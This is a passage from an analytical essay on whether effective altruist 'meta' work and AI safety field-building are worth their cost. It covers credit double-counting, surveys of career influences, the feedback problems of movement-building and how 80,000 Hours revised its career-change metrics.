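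By this reasoning, none of Alice's five organisations has made an error in its own accounts. But a donor who funds all five because each has a good ratio can still spend more than they raise. Another participant gave an example. Suppose GiveWell spends $6 on research and the charity The Life You Can Save spends $6 promoting it, and together they raise $10 that neither could have raised alone. If GiveWell will do the research whatever happens, someone who gives $6 to The Life You Can Save raises $10 for charity. But if one donor covers both costs, she spends $12 to raise $10 and should fund neither.

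So a leverage ratio that is right for a small donor can be misleading for a large one. Coefficient Giving pays for much of the chain in AI safety. That puts it close to the position of the donor who covers both costs, so it has to judge the chain as a whole.

How often this happens depends on how much credit organisations claim. In the same discussion, a participant from 80,000 Hours said it rarely claimed more than 30% of a career change, and most often assumed it had only brought the change forward by six months to four years. If Alice's five organisations had each claimed 30% of her $2,000, their claims would still have added up to 150% of the gain, but each would have seen that it had spent $1,000 to get $600.

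Todd also pointed out that organisations can miss some of their impact. In his example, Bob has an 80% chance of taking the pledge and Carla has a 90% chance. A workshop by 80,000 Hours adds ten percentage points to each, so Carla signs. A talk by Giving What We Can then adds another ten points for Bob, and he signs too. Carla says the talk would have persuaded her anyway, so 80,000 Hours gets no credit for her, and it gets none for making Bob easier to persuade. Shah replied that the example depends on the effects being small. He described a student whom a local group has brought to a 30% chance of pledging and who then signs at an 80,000 Hours workshop. 80,000 Hours would count the whole pledge, and the local group would probably count a good part of it as well.

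Giving What We Can still counts the full value of a donation that required both it and GiveWell, because it wants an incentive to work with such donors. But it has found a way to avoid double counting between itself and whoever brings in a pledge. Whitfield recommends that the recruiter count $10,000 for bringing in the pledge and that Giving What We Can count the other $5,000 for keeping the pledger giving. The split is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't resolve the overlap with GiveWell.

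### What would have happened anyway

All these figures depend on an estimate of what people would have done without the organisation. Shah expected that effective altruism would have grown somewhat by word of mouth and that some people would have got good career advice from friends, though nobody knew how many. This uncertainty makes it easier for bias to affect the estimate, although, as Shah noted, uncertainty alone doesn't make an estimate too high. An organisation will overestimate its effect if it underestimates how well things would have gone without it.

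He contrasted this with direct work, where randomised trials can in theory settle the question. A commenter replied that a trial can show whether bednets prevent malaria, but not whether a particular donation leads to more nets. Direct charities therefore have a version of the same problem, although they at least know the effect of the nets themselves.

Giving What We Can relied on asking its members what they would have given without it. Shah thought every Berkeley member who pledged would have done so if any sort of pledge had existed, but he guessed that some had credited Giving What We Can anyway. In *Giving What We Can needs your help this Christmas*, the organisation answered that members could also understate its effect. Many who said they would have given 10% regardless also called the pledge a useful commitment device, so they may have overestimated what they would have given without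 it.

The surveys behind Whitfield's evaluation suggested that the previous evaluation had erred in both directions. Five of the nine largest donors contacted who gave through the website without a pledge replied. Only one said that Giving What We Can had increased the amount given, by about $4,000, or 0.3% of the group's donations. Whitfield therefore excluded everyone who had given $140,000 or more in a year, which removed about $20 million, or 45% of all donations without a pledge. The previous evaluation had counted nine of its ten largest donors of this kind and had probably overstated the organisation's impact on them. However, ordinary pledgers attributed more of their giving to Giving What We Can than before, and Whitfield concluded that the earlier estimate for pledges had been too low. Whitfield assumed that people who didn't answer were influenced half as much as those who did,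 but admits having no strong reason for this cautious choice.

### Shah's reassessment

Shah reread his post in December 2021, after he had left this kind of work. He still thought each trap was worth remembering, but he thought the post's main weakness was that it did not show that any of them had happened. Most of his examples described what might be happening inside an organisation. People who worked there could have said more, but he had not seen them publish such criticism.

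If he were writing it again, he would describe the work by its properties instead of calling it "meta". One property is a long chain of steps between the work and its impact, which lets errors in an estimate compound. Another is that several organisations pursue the same outcome, so donors need to worry about marginal returns and shared credit. The work he called meta in 2016 had both properties, but other work can have them too. A commenter told him at the time that groups trying to reduce existential risk also run many activities of uneven value and compete for credit when they persuade someone to join. Donors can ask about each property separately without settling whether GiveWell or 80,000 Hours counts as meta.

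He had also moved towards his critics on growth, and now thought marginal returns were more likely to be rising than falling. But he added that if a movement would have grown exponentially anyway, an organisation can't take credit for the growth merely because it was there at the time, which weakens the usual argument for rising returns. He would also have said more about the benefits of meta work, which he had left out because he thought people already knew them.

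### Other people's time

Shah had come to believe more strongly that estimates often leave out costs that fall on people outside the organisation. His best example in 2016 was an effort to start new local groups. Its organisers estimated that each hour of staff time had generated between $187 and $1,270. This left out the time of the people recruited to run the groups, which Shah put at about 20 hours per group. Including it lowered the range to between $167 and $890. He also suspected that more of the new groups had gone silent than even the pessimistic estimate allowed for, and he ended up with about $200 an hour. He still thought the effort was worthwhile because it had other benefits that nobody had counted, but he found it much less exciting than it had first seemed.

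Todd thought the organisers might be giving up little by running the group, since they would probably have spent much of that time on leisure. Shah strongly disagreed. One organiser of the Berkeley group reported spending about ten hours a week on it, time that would otherwise probably have gone to another class, paid work as a teaching assistant or research with a professor. Todd agreed that giving up a research project could be a significant loss, but he thought running a group was among the best ways for a student to prepare for a career.

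By 2021 people working on the AI safety pipeline were often asking Shah for an hour or two of his time. He valued that time highly and doubted that it appeared in anyone's cost-effectiveness analysis. A project that asks forty researchers for two hours each uses two working weeks of research time without recording any cost. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* counts a programme's budget as its cost, which leaves out advice that researchers give for free. Whitfield's evaluation of Giving What We Can does count what its staff might have donated if they had taken better-paid jobs, an amount roughly equal to the organisation's entire spending. But it ignores volunteers' time, assuming that the skills they gain make up for it. That may well be true of students, but an experienced researcher who advises a pipeline project probably learns less, and her hours are worth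 more to the field.

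## The case for more movement-building

Todd replied to Hurford on 26 September 2015, after seeing people cite the meta trap as a reason not to donate to meta-charities. He thought everyone already agreed that a movement should not consist entirely of meta work, that returns would eventually diminish and that many meta projects would fail. These points do not establish whether the movement has too much meta work or too little. To judge that, a donor needs to know what share of resources goes to meta work now and what share would be best, and Hurford had offered only his own 50:50 split.

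### How much of the money was meta

In 2014 donors gave about $40 million on GiveWell's recommendations, while the movement spent a couple of million dollars on meta activities. Todd therefore put the meta share at under 5%. If the whole movement adopted Hurford's split, meta work would have to grow tenfold. Todd guessed that the best share was 10–20%, which was lower than Hurford's but still at least twice the existing share.

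A commenter who was compiling organisations' budgets checked the estimate. The first count found $4.2 million for meta organisations and $52 million for direct charities, which put meta's share between 7% and 8%. The commenter then added grants by the Open Philanthropy Project to the direct side and set aside $2.1 million of doubtful cases, including the Center for Applied Rationality, which earned about half its revenue by selling workshops. That left $3.2 million for meta and $62 million for everything else, which reduced meta's share to about 5%.

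The result depends on how meta is defined. Counting the whole grey area as meta raises the share to about 8%, while counting GiveWell as non-meta, as Hurford did, lowers it to less than 2%. By Hurford's definition, then, the movement was spending very little on the work that worried him, and a 50:50 split would have meant roughly a thirtyfold increase.

It also depends on who counts as a member. One donor, half of a couple who expected to give about 50% of their donations to meta-charities that year, could not see how the 5% figure could be right. It would require nine similar donors to give nothing to meta for every couple like them, and this donor knew hardly anyone who planned to give less than 5%. Todd replied that many people follow GiveWell's recommendations without taking part in the community, though he granted that active members probably gave a larger share to meta. Others doubted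 that these less involved donors belonged to the movement, since some may never have heard of it.

Todd thought selection effects explained why meta work seemed so popular. The people most enthusiastic about it are also the most likely to attend events and write on the forum, so anyone who judges by the members they meet will overestimate its popularity. This is surely right, but it hardly weakens Hurford's warning, which he addressed to the forum's readers. Hurford also did not accept that the movement needed more meta work. In the comments under *EA risks falling into a meta trap*, he wrote that the balance was "clearly toward there being too much meta work", though he gave no figures and allowed that he could be wrong.

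Todd's positive case was that meta work had produced very large returns and that hardly anyone funded it. Many meta-charities had decent evidence of leverage ratios above 10, and some, such as GiveWell, had exceeded 1,000. GiveWell had spent millions and now worked with a foundation that had billions. Americans gave $360 billion a year to charity, and only a few million of that, about 0.001%, went to effective altruist meta work. (Todd wrote 0.0003%, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) However, the leverage ratios are averages, and GiveWell's depends on a single foundation. Spending another million dollars on meta work in 2015 was unlikely to attract another foundation like it.

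### Which way to push

Todd thought donors should bring the movement's overall spending closer to the ideal split, rather than each copy that split in their own giving. If a donor thinks the movement should spend 10–20% on meta and sees it spending 5%, he recommends that she give most of her money to meta and perhaps a quarter to direct work, to learn from it and show others that she takes it seriously.

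Suppose, for example, that active members give $20 of every $100 and silent donors give the other $80 to bednets. If the active members put three-quarters of their money into meta, as Todd advises, the movement as a whole spends 15% on it, the middle of his target range. If they put in half, as the puzzled donor did, the movement already spends 10%. But if active members control half the money, following Todd's advice brings the total to 37.5%, far above his target. So the advice is safe only while someone keeps track of what everyone else is giving.

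Some commenters objected to reasoning from shares. One argued that a donor should ask which charity would do most with her next dollar, and that people were choosing their ideal percentages more or less arbitrarily. Another replied that a donor can compare two meta-charities directly, but to compare a meta-charity with a bednet charity she also needs some idea of how much progress in one area is worth relative to the other, which the current balance helps her estimate. The commenter who had compiled the budgets added that a donor can shift the balance in only one direction, so even if meta is below its ideal share, animal welfare may be further below its own.

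Others worried about where the growth in hiring was heading. GiveWell had grown from 18 full-time staff in March 2015 to 30 by September, and the Centre for Effective Altruism was advertising 13 positions. One commenter said people had upvoted Hurford's post because of hiring like this, in which organisations kept creating jobs for effective altruists they knew without committing in advance to a stopping point. A defender replied that the hiring had only kept pace with the movement, that the Centre would probably fill about half of the positions, and that GiveWell aimed to keep its budget at 10% of the money it moved.

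That target limits GiveWell, which can grow only if its results do. Such a target is harder to apply to an organisation that produces career changes. The same defender suspected that many meta organisations hired too few people. Donors like a high leverage ratio, and a new employee lowers it immediately by adding to costs, while the results of their work may take two to five years to appear.

### Money and people

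Todd repeated the exercise with figures for 2019 in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). Meta work, which here included cause prioritisation and rationality, received $26 million of $416 million, or 6%. Adding the running costs of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy brought the share to 8%. He concluded that the movement was "a long way from being in a 'meta trap'".

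The movement's people were distributed very differently from its money. Among the most engaged respondents to a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 15% worked on movement-building, 12% on rationality and 10% on cause prioritisation, which together is more than a third. Only 6% worked on global poverty, which received 44% of the money. This difference may explain much of the disagreement in 2015, since Todd had counted dollars while Hurford had been thinking of the people he met.

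To combine the two, Todd valued a year of someone's work at $100,000, which brought the meta share to 18%. He warned that this value could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At $10,000 a year the share would be about 8%, and at $1 million it would be 33%. A commenter pointed out that many who listed movement-building were volunteers running local groups part-time, and calculated that halving the labour's value would reduce the share to 12%.

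Both 12% and 18% met the standard Todd had set in 2015. But people at a 2020 meeting of the movement's leaders thought the ideal was 23%, and 80,000 Hours quotes Todd's own guess as roughly similar. The target had risen as the movement approached it. One would expect this from Hurford's story of the axe, but both targets were little more than guesses, and people can also have good reasons to revise a guess.

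### Bergal's proposal

In AI safety, the argument is now mainly about careers. Asya Bergal (2026) argued in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that many of the marginal hires at technical and policy organisations would do more good by founding field-building organisations or joining them early. A marginal hire is someone an organisation only just decides to take on, so it would lose relatively little by not hiring them. The employers Bergal listed included Redwood Research and METR, which do technical safety work, the UK's AI Security Institute, and the safety teams at Anthropic.

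Bergal makes field-building grants at Coefficient Giving, on a team of 11 that gave away more than $150 million in 2025. When she joined in 2021, she spent half her time on grants for technical safety research. She then moved to field-building full-time because she thought that team had several times as much impact, perhaps ten times. By 2026 opportunities in technical research looked significantly better to her, so field-building's advantage has presumably shrunk, but she still considers it massively underrated.

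Bergal started from the multiplier argument, and most of her evidence concerns one of its premises, that organisers can recruit people as talented as themselves. She thinks the evidence shows that fairly simple programmes reliably change what people do, even if careers also depend on many accidents.

### What the surveys found

Her main evidence is a survey that her team ran in 2023. The 329 respondents worked on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI, or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, research and policy organisations and field-building groups, along with promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, without suggesting answers. Some wrote things like "my partner", but 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

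| Influence named among the top four, 2023 | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| University groups | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS, under its earlier name SERI MATS | 2% |

A respondent needed to name only one funded programme to count towards the 60%. If everyone in that group named exactly one, and all respondents filled in four places, funded programmes would account for 15% of the places. The true share is probably higher, but the 60% figure doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to field-building.

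Bergal gave several reasons for caution. Her team found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through field-building organisations. Respondents knew Coefficient Giving was asking, which may have brought its grantees to mind. Their answers were self-reported and mainly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022. She said her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published percentages are uncorrected.

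The way the team found respondents could have raised the survey figure considerably. As a hypothetical example, if half of the respondents came through grantees and 80% of that half named a grantee, while only 40% of the others did, the survey figure would be 60%. If only a tenth of the field had such ties to grantees, the figure for the whole field would be 44%, which would still be impressive.

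A more serious limitation is that the team surveyed only people who had entered the field or were likely to. Eighty-two of them named a university group, but one can't tell from that number whether the groups are excellent or mediocre without also knowing how many students passed through them and did something else, how many the groups put off, and how many of the 82 would have found the field anyway.

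An earlier survey has the same limitation, though its designers chose the respondents more systematically. In late 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited 242 people whom its staff and advisers thought likely to have especially valuable careers, and 217 replied. It paid each respondent $200 for probably about three hours' work. Some of the advisers who suggested names worked at organisations the survey covered. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Eli Rose described the results as "primarily data about success stories" and thought most of the effects dated from 2015 to 2018.

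Open Philanthropy did more in this survey to separate the movement's influence from other influences. It asked respondents what had increased the good they could be expected to do, relative to people of similar ability and background such as siblings or classmates, and then to choose the four most important factors. They listed 867 in total, of which about 45–50% clearly related to effective altruism or neighbouring communities. The rest included factors such as a supportive family or an open mind.

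Open Philanthropy also asked about 34 organisations, bodies of writing and groups, and converted the answers into points. None received more than 10% of the points, and the highest-scoring received about 40 times as many as the lowest-scoring. Before the survey, Rose and a colleague had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have over 100 times as much impact as the rest. The flatter result suggests that useful work isn't confined to one or two exceptional programmes, which is good news for someone thinking of starting an ordinary one. However, respondents could give the highest rating no more than three times, which may have flattened the results somewhat.

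Groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40–55% of all the groups' impact. Rose thought this suggested there might be room for much more at places like Princeton and MIT. That is plausible, but the successful groups may have had unusual organisers or an established research community nearby, which a grant can't easily reproduce.

### How much a programme changes a career

Bergal supplemented the survey with accounts from nine people whose work she thinks valuable, and acknowledged that she had chosen them somewhat selectively. Some of the effects they describe are very large. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. He said it "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", where he developed its research agenda and found its first staff. Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, had expected to go into finance. A call with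 80,000 Hours persuaded him to stop trying to be certain about AI safety and gather information instead. The call also put him in touch with people working in the field.

Other accounts suggest a smaller effect. Catherine Brewer, who makes grants in AI governance, guessed that being around people in Oxford who thought about AI safety made her take it seriously perhaps six months sooner, though this then led her to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, a colleague whose endorsement Bergal quotes, would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster. If someone works in the field for five years, recruiting her six months earlier adds a tenth as much as recruiting her when she would otherwise have stayed out. A survey of people's most important influences counts both as successes.

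Four of the nine do technical safety research. The other five make grants, run field-building projects or present videos that introduce people to AI risk. Bergal chose the examples, so this split isn't an estimate for the field, but it shows that a programme can greatly change someone's career and still lead them into meta work.

### Comparing the two jobs

A researcher can't tell from this evidence whether she should leave her job. Bergal acknowledged that she has no rigorous method for comparing field-building with direct work, and she thinks people could make plausible cases for a variety of answers. She bases her claim about marginal hires on her own intuitions and those of colleagues. 80,000 Hours endorses the claim, but its agreement adds little independent evidence because it cites the same survey and both Bergal and Todd commented on drafts of its guide.

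The defenders' best argument depends on who would otherwise take each job. Suppose a researcher would produce 10 units of good in her current job, and the next candidate would produce 9. In a field-building job she would produce 8, but the next candidate would produce only 4. If she moves, the research organisation loses one unit and the field-building organisation gains four, a net gain of three, even though she is better at research.

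80,000 Hours reports figures that fit this pattern. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 fellows of other kinds. Most participants in a Kairos programme for building university groups have gone into research instead. Kairos had three staff in January 2026, although it ran SPAR, the largest research training programme in the field. It has since raised $50 million. One strong early employee could make a considerable difference to an organisation with so few staff.

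Able people may also avoid such jobs even if the jobs are more valuable. 80,000 Hours says that field-building usually pays less than technical work, looks less impressive on a CV and has no clear career path, and that people move more easily from direct work into field-building than back again. One reader of Bergal's essay proposed that funders insure people against this risk. If a funder wanted someone to try field-building, it would promise them $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the attempt failed and they couldn't find another decent job. In 2012 MacAskill wondered why, if meta-charity was such a good idea, there wasn't already more of it. Poor rewards for the people who do it could be part of the answer.

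But the example above depends on the research post being easy to fill. 80,000 Hours also says that the best candidate for a safety job is often much better than the second best, and that organisations sometimes fail to fill senior posts. If the next researcher would produce 5 units instead of 9, the move loses 5 units and gains 4. Bergal limits her claim to marginal hires, for whom the gap between candidates should be smaller, but nobody has measured that gap.

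The large number of research fellows can also be used to argue against her. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000–2,500 of them to finish in 2026, in a field that had a little over a thousand full-time workers the year before. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so the fellows are probably able. If organisations can't find enough senior staff to supervise them, bringing in more junior researchers will add little. The figures therefore make a good case for field-builders who found organisations, manage people or train generalists, and a weaker one for those who would recruit more aspiring researchers.

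Researchers who support Bergal don't all support the move she recommends. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed that field-building is underrated and that people do too little of it. But he put more emphasis on field-building by people who also do direct work, because he thinks the two complement each other, and he wanted researchers to spend a larger share of their time on it. His colleague Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, regards MATS as at least a competitive way to produce research. He did not know how many of the marginal hires could do what Bergal had in mind, but he thought those who could should strongly consider it.

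The 2020 survey partly supports Greenblatt. When Rose included direct interactions with particular people, such as conversations and introductions, these received about 30% of the credit for the largest effects on respondents, compared with 40% for organisations. Bergal likewise thinks programmes work partly by giving newcomers time with experienced people. That requires researchers and policy staff, and each one who leaves for field-building makes that time slightly harder to provide. Greenblatt's arrangement keeps them in the field but takes up research hours, which Shah complained nobody was counting.

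### How much time is left

Several of Bergal's readers thought AI might advance too quickly for recruitment to be worthwhile. One expected that perhaps half the people who began serious work on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. This reader would already start giving less priority to the early stages of recruitment, but thought the concern applied much less to policy and communication. Another participant disputed the premise, arguing that people in AI safety have most of their impact by helping others understand the situation, and little through their research.

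Bergal replied that people, including some university students, often begin useful work within a year of getting involved, so most field-building still looks very good even if little time remains. She made an exception for work with much younger people. Her reply addresses how long people take to become useful, but not the possibility that AI systems could overtake them the following year.

The 2020 survey also suggests a slower process. Open Philanthropy estimated that respondents had often taken two to four years after first hearing about effective altruism, or similar ideas, to become involved enough for its advisers to recommend them. This interval differs from Bergal's because people can do useful work before an adviser notices them. There are also many more programmes now. But if the most important work has to be done by 2030, someone recruited in 2026 has three years left to contribute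 if they need one year to become useful, and only one if they need three.

A reader who favoured field-building argued that much more money would arrive over the next few years, from Anthropic employees among others, and that good people and projects to fund would then be scarcer than money. Programmes take time to produce both, which is a reason to start now. This argument makes Bergal's case depend on forecasts about both donations and AI.

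### The warnings that remain

Supporters of movement-building have a good answer to the fear that chains of impact produce nothing. People in research posts name the programmes that helped them get there, and some chains have led to organisations such as Apollo. Bergal focuses on AI safety, so most of Hurford's complaint about donors who use meta work to avoid choosing a cause does not apply to her argument. She encourages even people who distrust field-building in general to look for specific projects they would support, though some of her critics believe that the field's growth has done net harm.

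The 2023 figures mostly don't address Shah's worries about measurement. They describe what programmes did in the past, on average, for people who turned out well, whereas Bergal's advice concerns what the next founder will achieve. A respondent could also name a university group, 80,000 Hours and a conference, and the results would list each as a top influence on the same career. Open Philanthropy's 2020 points system had the same weakness, because respondents rated each influence separately and could rate several highly.

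The multiplier argument also leaves out what recruits give up. One reader of Bergal's essay had met dozens of people with experience in fields like public health who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. A supporter replied that AI safety needs many kinds of staff and that two doctors with public health backgrounds now do exceptional work in it. The supporter added that Kairos had tried to word its decision emails to encourage applicants with other strengths to consider other options. That is sensible, but a recruit who leaves a valuable job still adds only the difference in value between the new work and the old, which the surveys did not measure.

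Both defences also lack a rule for when to stop. Todd at least had a range, 10–20%, that people could check the movement's spending against. Bergal's claim has a limit in principle, because each researcher who moves makes the next one harder to spare. But she doesn't estimate how many should move, and the colleague who said he would reassign people if he had a magic wand specified only "a decent number".

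## Does feedback from results reach movement-builders?

A movement with no rule for when to stop recruiting might still find the right amount by trial and error, but only if its members can recognize their errors, and critics of meta work doubt that they can. Kaufman thought movement-building gave only limited feedback. If he was right, people could work hard and carefully for years without noticing that they were in the meta trap.

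### From practice to improvement

Organisations improve by acting, seeing the results and correcting course. Software teams do this very quickly. *What EA can learn from startups* describes how developers use repeated feedback to learn whether a change was good. It contrasts this with effective altruism, where the usual way to tackle a question is to "think real hard, then write ten thousand words".

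An organizer who changes the reading list for her ten-week AI safety course may have to wait two or three years to learn whether the new list produces more researchers, because her students must first finish their degrees and find jobs. By then they will also have read blogs, gone to conferences and made friends in the field, so it will be hard to tell which of these mattered. She also can't observe what the same students would have done without her course.

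She can't wait three years to plan the autumn course, so she goes by what she can count now, such as applications, completions and satisfaction scores. Her funder sees even less and asks for the same numbers. At first these proxy metrics probably track what matters, since a course that nobody finishes won't produce many researchers. But once her next grant depends on the completion rate, she has a reason to make the course easier, or to prefer students who are already committed and would have joined the field anyway. Completions then rise while the number of additional researchers stays the same. Shah feared this distortion in groups that counted pledges. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

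Under these conditions, a movement-builder still gets better with experience at filling a course and keeping people in it, and so does everyone she competes with for grants.

### What a trial would need

A randomised trial could show her what would have happened without the course. Suppose that 20% of suitable applicants enter the field if she turns them away and 30% do if she admits them, which would be a very good result for a ten-week course. She picks whom to admit by lottery and later compares the two groups. The number of people she needs in each group is

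(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives her an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The middle bracket measures how much the two shares would vary by chance. She therefore has to admit about 290 people and turn away another 290, and many programmes admit fewer than that in a year.

With only 30 people in each group, her chance of detecting the effect drops to about 15%. The result would be significant only if the groups differed by about 22 percentage points, more than twice the true effect, so a significant result from such a small trial would exaggerate the effect. She could pool ten such cohorts, but the course and the field would have changed by the time she had them. Programmes with weaker effects need far larger trials. For an article that raises the share from 2% to 3%, the formula gives about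 3,800 people per group.

Large programmes have fewer excuses for not measuring their effects. 80,000 Hours received 9,444 applications for career advice in 2024 and gave 1,317 calls (80,000 Hours (2025)). It could hold a lottery among applicants close to its admission bar, whom it can hardly tell apart. This would cost little and would measure the effect on marginal participants, which Shah thought donors most needed to know. A programme that dislikes lotteries could compare people just above the bar with people just below it. Comparing everyone it accepted with everyone it rejected would be much less informative, because the accepted applicants were more promising to begin with.

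Even with a large trial, a programme's impact is hard to measure if a few people account for most of it. Among 290 participants, two or three may matter more than all the others combined, and a difference in the share who enter the field is weak evidence of whether the programme produced those two or three.

### Are the loops really longer?

Some people who know the work well see it differently. Trevor Levin, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that field-building often has "shorter feedback loops than other types of work". Shlegeris feels that the field is somewhat better off each year because of capacity-building done in that year or the one before. Bergal likewise says that recruits often become useful within a year, and one of her readers has seen this even among high-school students.

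Levin is surely right about part of the feedback loop. The organiser of a retreat knows the same evening whether people enjoyed it, and a few weeks later whether they have applied for anything. If Bergal is also right, the organiser can find out within a year which of them are working in the field, which shortens the delay a great deal. But the organiser still doesn't know what they would have done without the retreat. A student who starts research eight months later may have been about to start anyway, and those who begin quickly may also be the ones who needed the least persuading.

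Another reply is that critics compare movement-building with the wrong kind of direct work. Malaria rates are easy to observe, but a safety researcher can learn within weeks whether an experiment worked without learning whether the finding will help prevent a catastrophe. One participant in the discussion of Bergal's essay believes that most current alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is useless, and would be surprised if alignment differed from other fields in this respect. Many researchers would disagree, but there is no measure comparable to the malaria rate that could show who is right.

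*Feedback from where*, a critique of how effective altruist organisations measure themselves, faults even GiveWell and the Against Malaria Foundation for focusing on the number of bed nets distributed instead of the change in malaria where the nets went. This seems too harsh, since trials have tested what nets do, whereas nobody has established how much good an average course completion does.

AI safety recruiters and researchers both get quick feedback on how well they practise their craft, but very little on whether the world is safer. Recruiters are also uncertain whether their programmes changed anyone's career, though they can reduce that uncertainty with surveys, interviews or trials. They can't get better feedback on whether the new careers do any good than the people they recruit can.

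### How 80,000 Hours counted career changes

80,000 Hours has tried for more than a decade to find out whether it changes people's careers, and it has published much of what went wrong. An early evaluation, *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, counted 107 people who had made a "significant plan change". Of these, 39 were earning to give, or taking well-paid work in order to donate. They expected to give more than £2.5 million over three years and attributed £700,000 of it to 80,000 Hours. By then they had given £200,000.

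Until 2015, 80,000 Hours defined a plan change as a shift of 20% or more in someone's confidence in a career path, cause or next step, caused by the organisation. Staff found such shifts hard to measure. Read literally, the definition also included people who had gone from 80% to 100% sure of what they already meant to do, although staff never counted them. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* then replaced this rule with one that counted a change if someone told the organisation that it had caused them to alter their intended career in a way they thought would increase their impact.

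The new definition was much easier to apply. Staff moved the difficult questions a sceptic would ask, such as whether a change was an improvement and whether it would have happened anyway, into a separate evaluation every year or two. The number they tracked from month to month therefore didn't account for either question.

80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* (2016) reports 74 new plan changes in 2014 and 353 in 2015. In October 2015, staff began scoring each change 0.1, 1 or 10 according to how much extra impact they expected from it. Moving to an organisation like GiveWell, largely because of 80,000 Hours, would typically score 10, and taking the Giving What We Can pledge would score 1.

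| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| New plan changes | 74 | 353 |
| The same changes in points | 148.7 | 326.9 |
| Points per change | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Cost to date per change | £2,665 | £1,088 |
| Cost to date per point | £974 | £821 |

The raw count of changes rose almost fivefold, while the points only slightly more than doubled. The cost of a change had fallen by 59% in a year, but the cost of a point had fallen by only 16%. Staff at 80,000 Hours cited falling costs to Shah, and these figures partly answer whether the cheaper changes were worth as much as the earlier ones. Up to 2015, at least, they were worth less on average.

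For 2017, 80,000 Hours then set a target of tripling the points, while also concentrating on changes that would score 10. 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes* explains that the planned projects were better suited to producing changes that scored 1, and that changes scoring 10 took one to three years to appear. The organisation dropped the target halfway through the year and concluded that it could have turned sooner to specialist content for people likely to make the bigger changes. This is close to what the feedback argument predicts, except that the staff noticed the problem within months. They later added scores of 100 and 1,000, as well as negative scores.

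Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, later found a more serious error in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review. She asked some of the people behind the most valuable career changes, in more detail, what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some said it had played a significantly smaller role than it claimed. Cotra estimated that the review had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. When staff re-examined their records, five changes that had scored 100 or more no longer met the standard. Staff had been too optimistic mainly about people who already had ties to effective altruism, because the community often helps such people change careers without 80,000 Hours.

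80,000 Hours also admitted that many of its donors had not found the points useful, and that the points had often been little help in setting its own priorities. This is the most damaging part of the episode for the hope that measurement will keep movement-builders on course. The organisation had put significant effort into calculating a figure that was too high, and the problem came to light only when a funder's analyst asked the same people better questions.

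In 2019 the equivalent of one full-time employee worked on two replacement measures. One examines the few most valuable changes in depth, and the other applies simpler criteria to a larger group. The first results showed that good feedback can be slow. 80,000 Hours (2020) reported 11 net new top changes and 188 that met the simpler criteria in November 2020. It thought it had produced fewer changes in each of 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget. Its leading explanation was that its rapidly growing reach up to 2017 had brought in a new audience, some of whom were easy to help. A manager would want to know about such a one-off boost before setting the next year's budget, but 80,000 Hours was still revising its view of 2017 three years later.

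The records also depend on who fills in a survey. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours removed the newsletter sign-up from its homepage, thinking it attracted people who weren't very engaged. Sign-ups were about 40% lower for eight months before anyone checked, and people who had subscribed through the homepage turned out to open their emails about as often as other subscribers. Because subscribers are much more likely to answer the impact survey, the mistake may also have made the evaluation worse.

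*Feedback from where* accused 80,000 Hours of tracking calls and plan changes instead of the long-run effects of its advice. Todd replied that this was a poor description, because staff also interviewed people who had made top changes and others who could assess their work. The previous year, a third party had carried out these interviews so that people would feel less pressure to please. He said the number of calls was only an early indicator, and staff had checked that it seemed to correlate with valuable changes. Evaluation took 5–10% of the team's time. This is a serious effort that few field-builders could match. An organisation with three employees that spent the same share of its time on evaluation would have about one day of staff time a week for it.

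One participant in that debate thought people avoid setting up feedback because they expect to be shamed for bad results, even though organisations that report a failure and change course usually meet with approval. 80,000 Hours' history supports the point about approval, since it kept growing after it published its errors. Outsiders now see less of those errors, though. It last updated its list of mistakes in early 2023, and it says its 2025 review is framed more positively than a longer version would have been.

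### Clicks, adverts and employers

Day to day, 80,000 Hours relies on quicker signals. Arden Koehler, a staff member, wrote that its estimates of the career changes it causes are very rough and that it gives them little weight. It reports engagement time and clicks on job adverts because they are much easier to measure and it thinks they tend to lead to career changes. But an organisation can also increase engagement by spending more on marketing. Around the end of 2023, 80,000 Hours said that changes in its marketing budget appeared to be the best predictor of changes in the time people spent on its website.

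The organisation spent $4.8 million on social media adverts and YouTube sponsorships between the start of 2023 and mid-2025. Results on the measures it was tracking met or exceeded expectations on average, and newsletter subscribers doubled from 279,000 at the end of 2022 to 563,000 two years later. Then an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the adverts were not attracting especially promising people as cheaply as the organisation wanted. It decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million.

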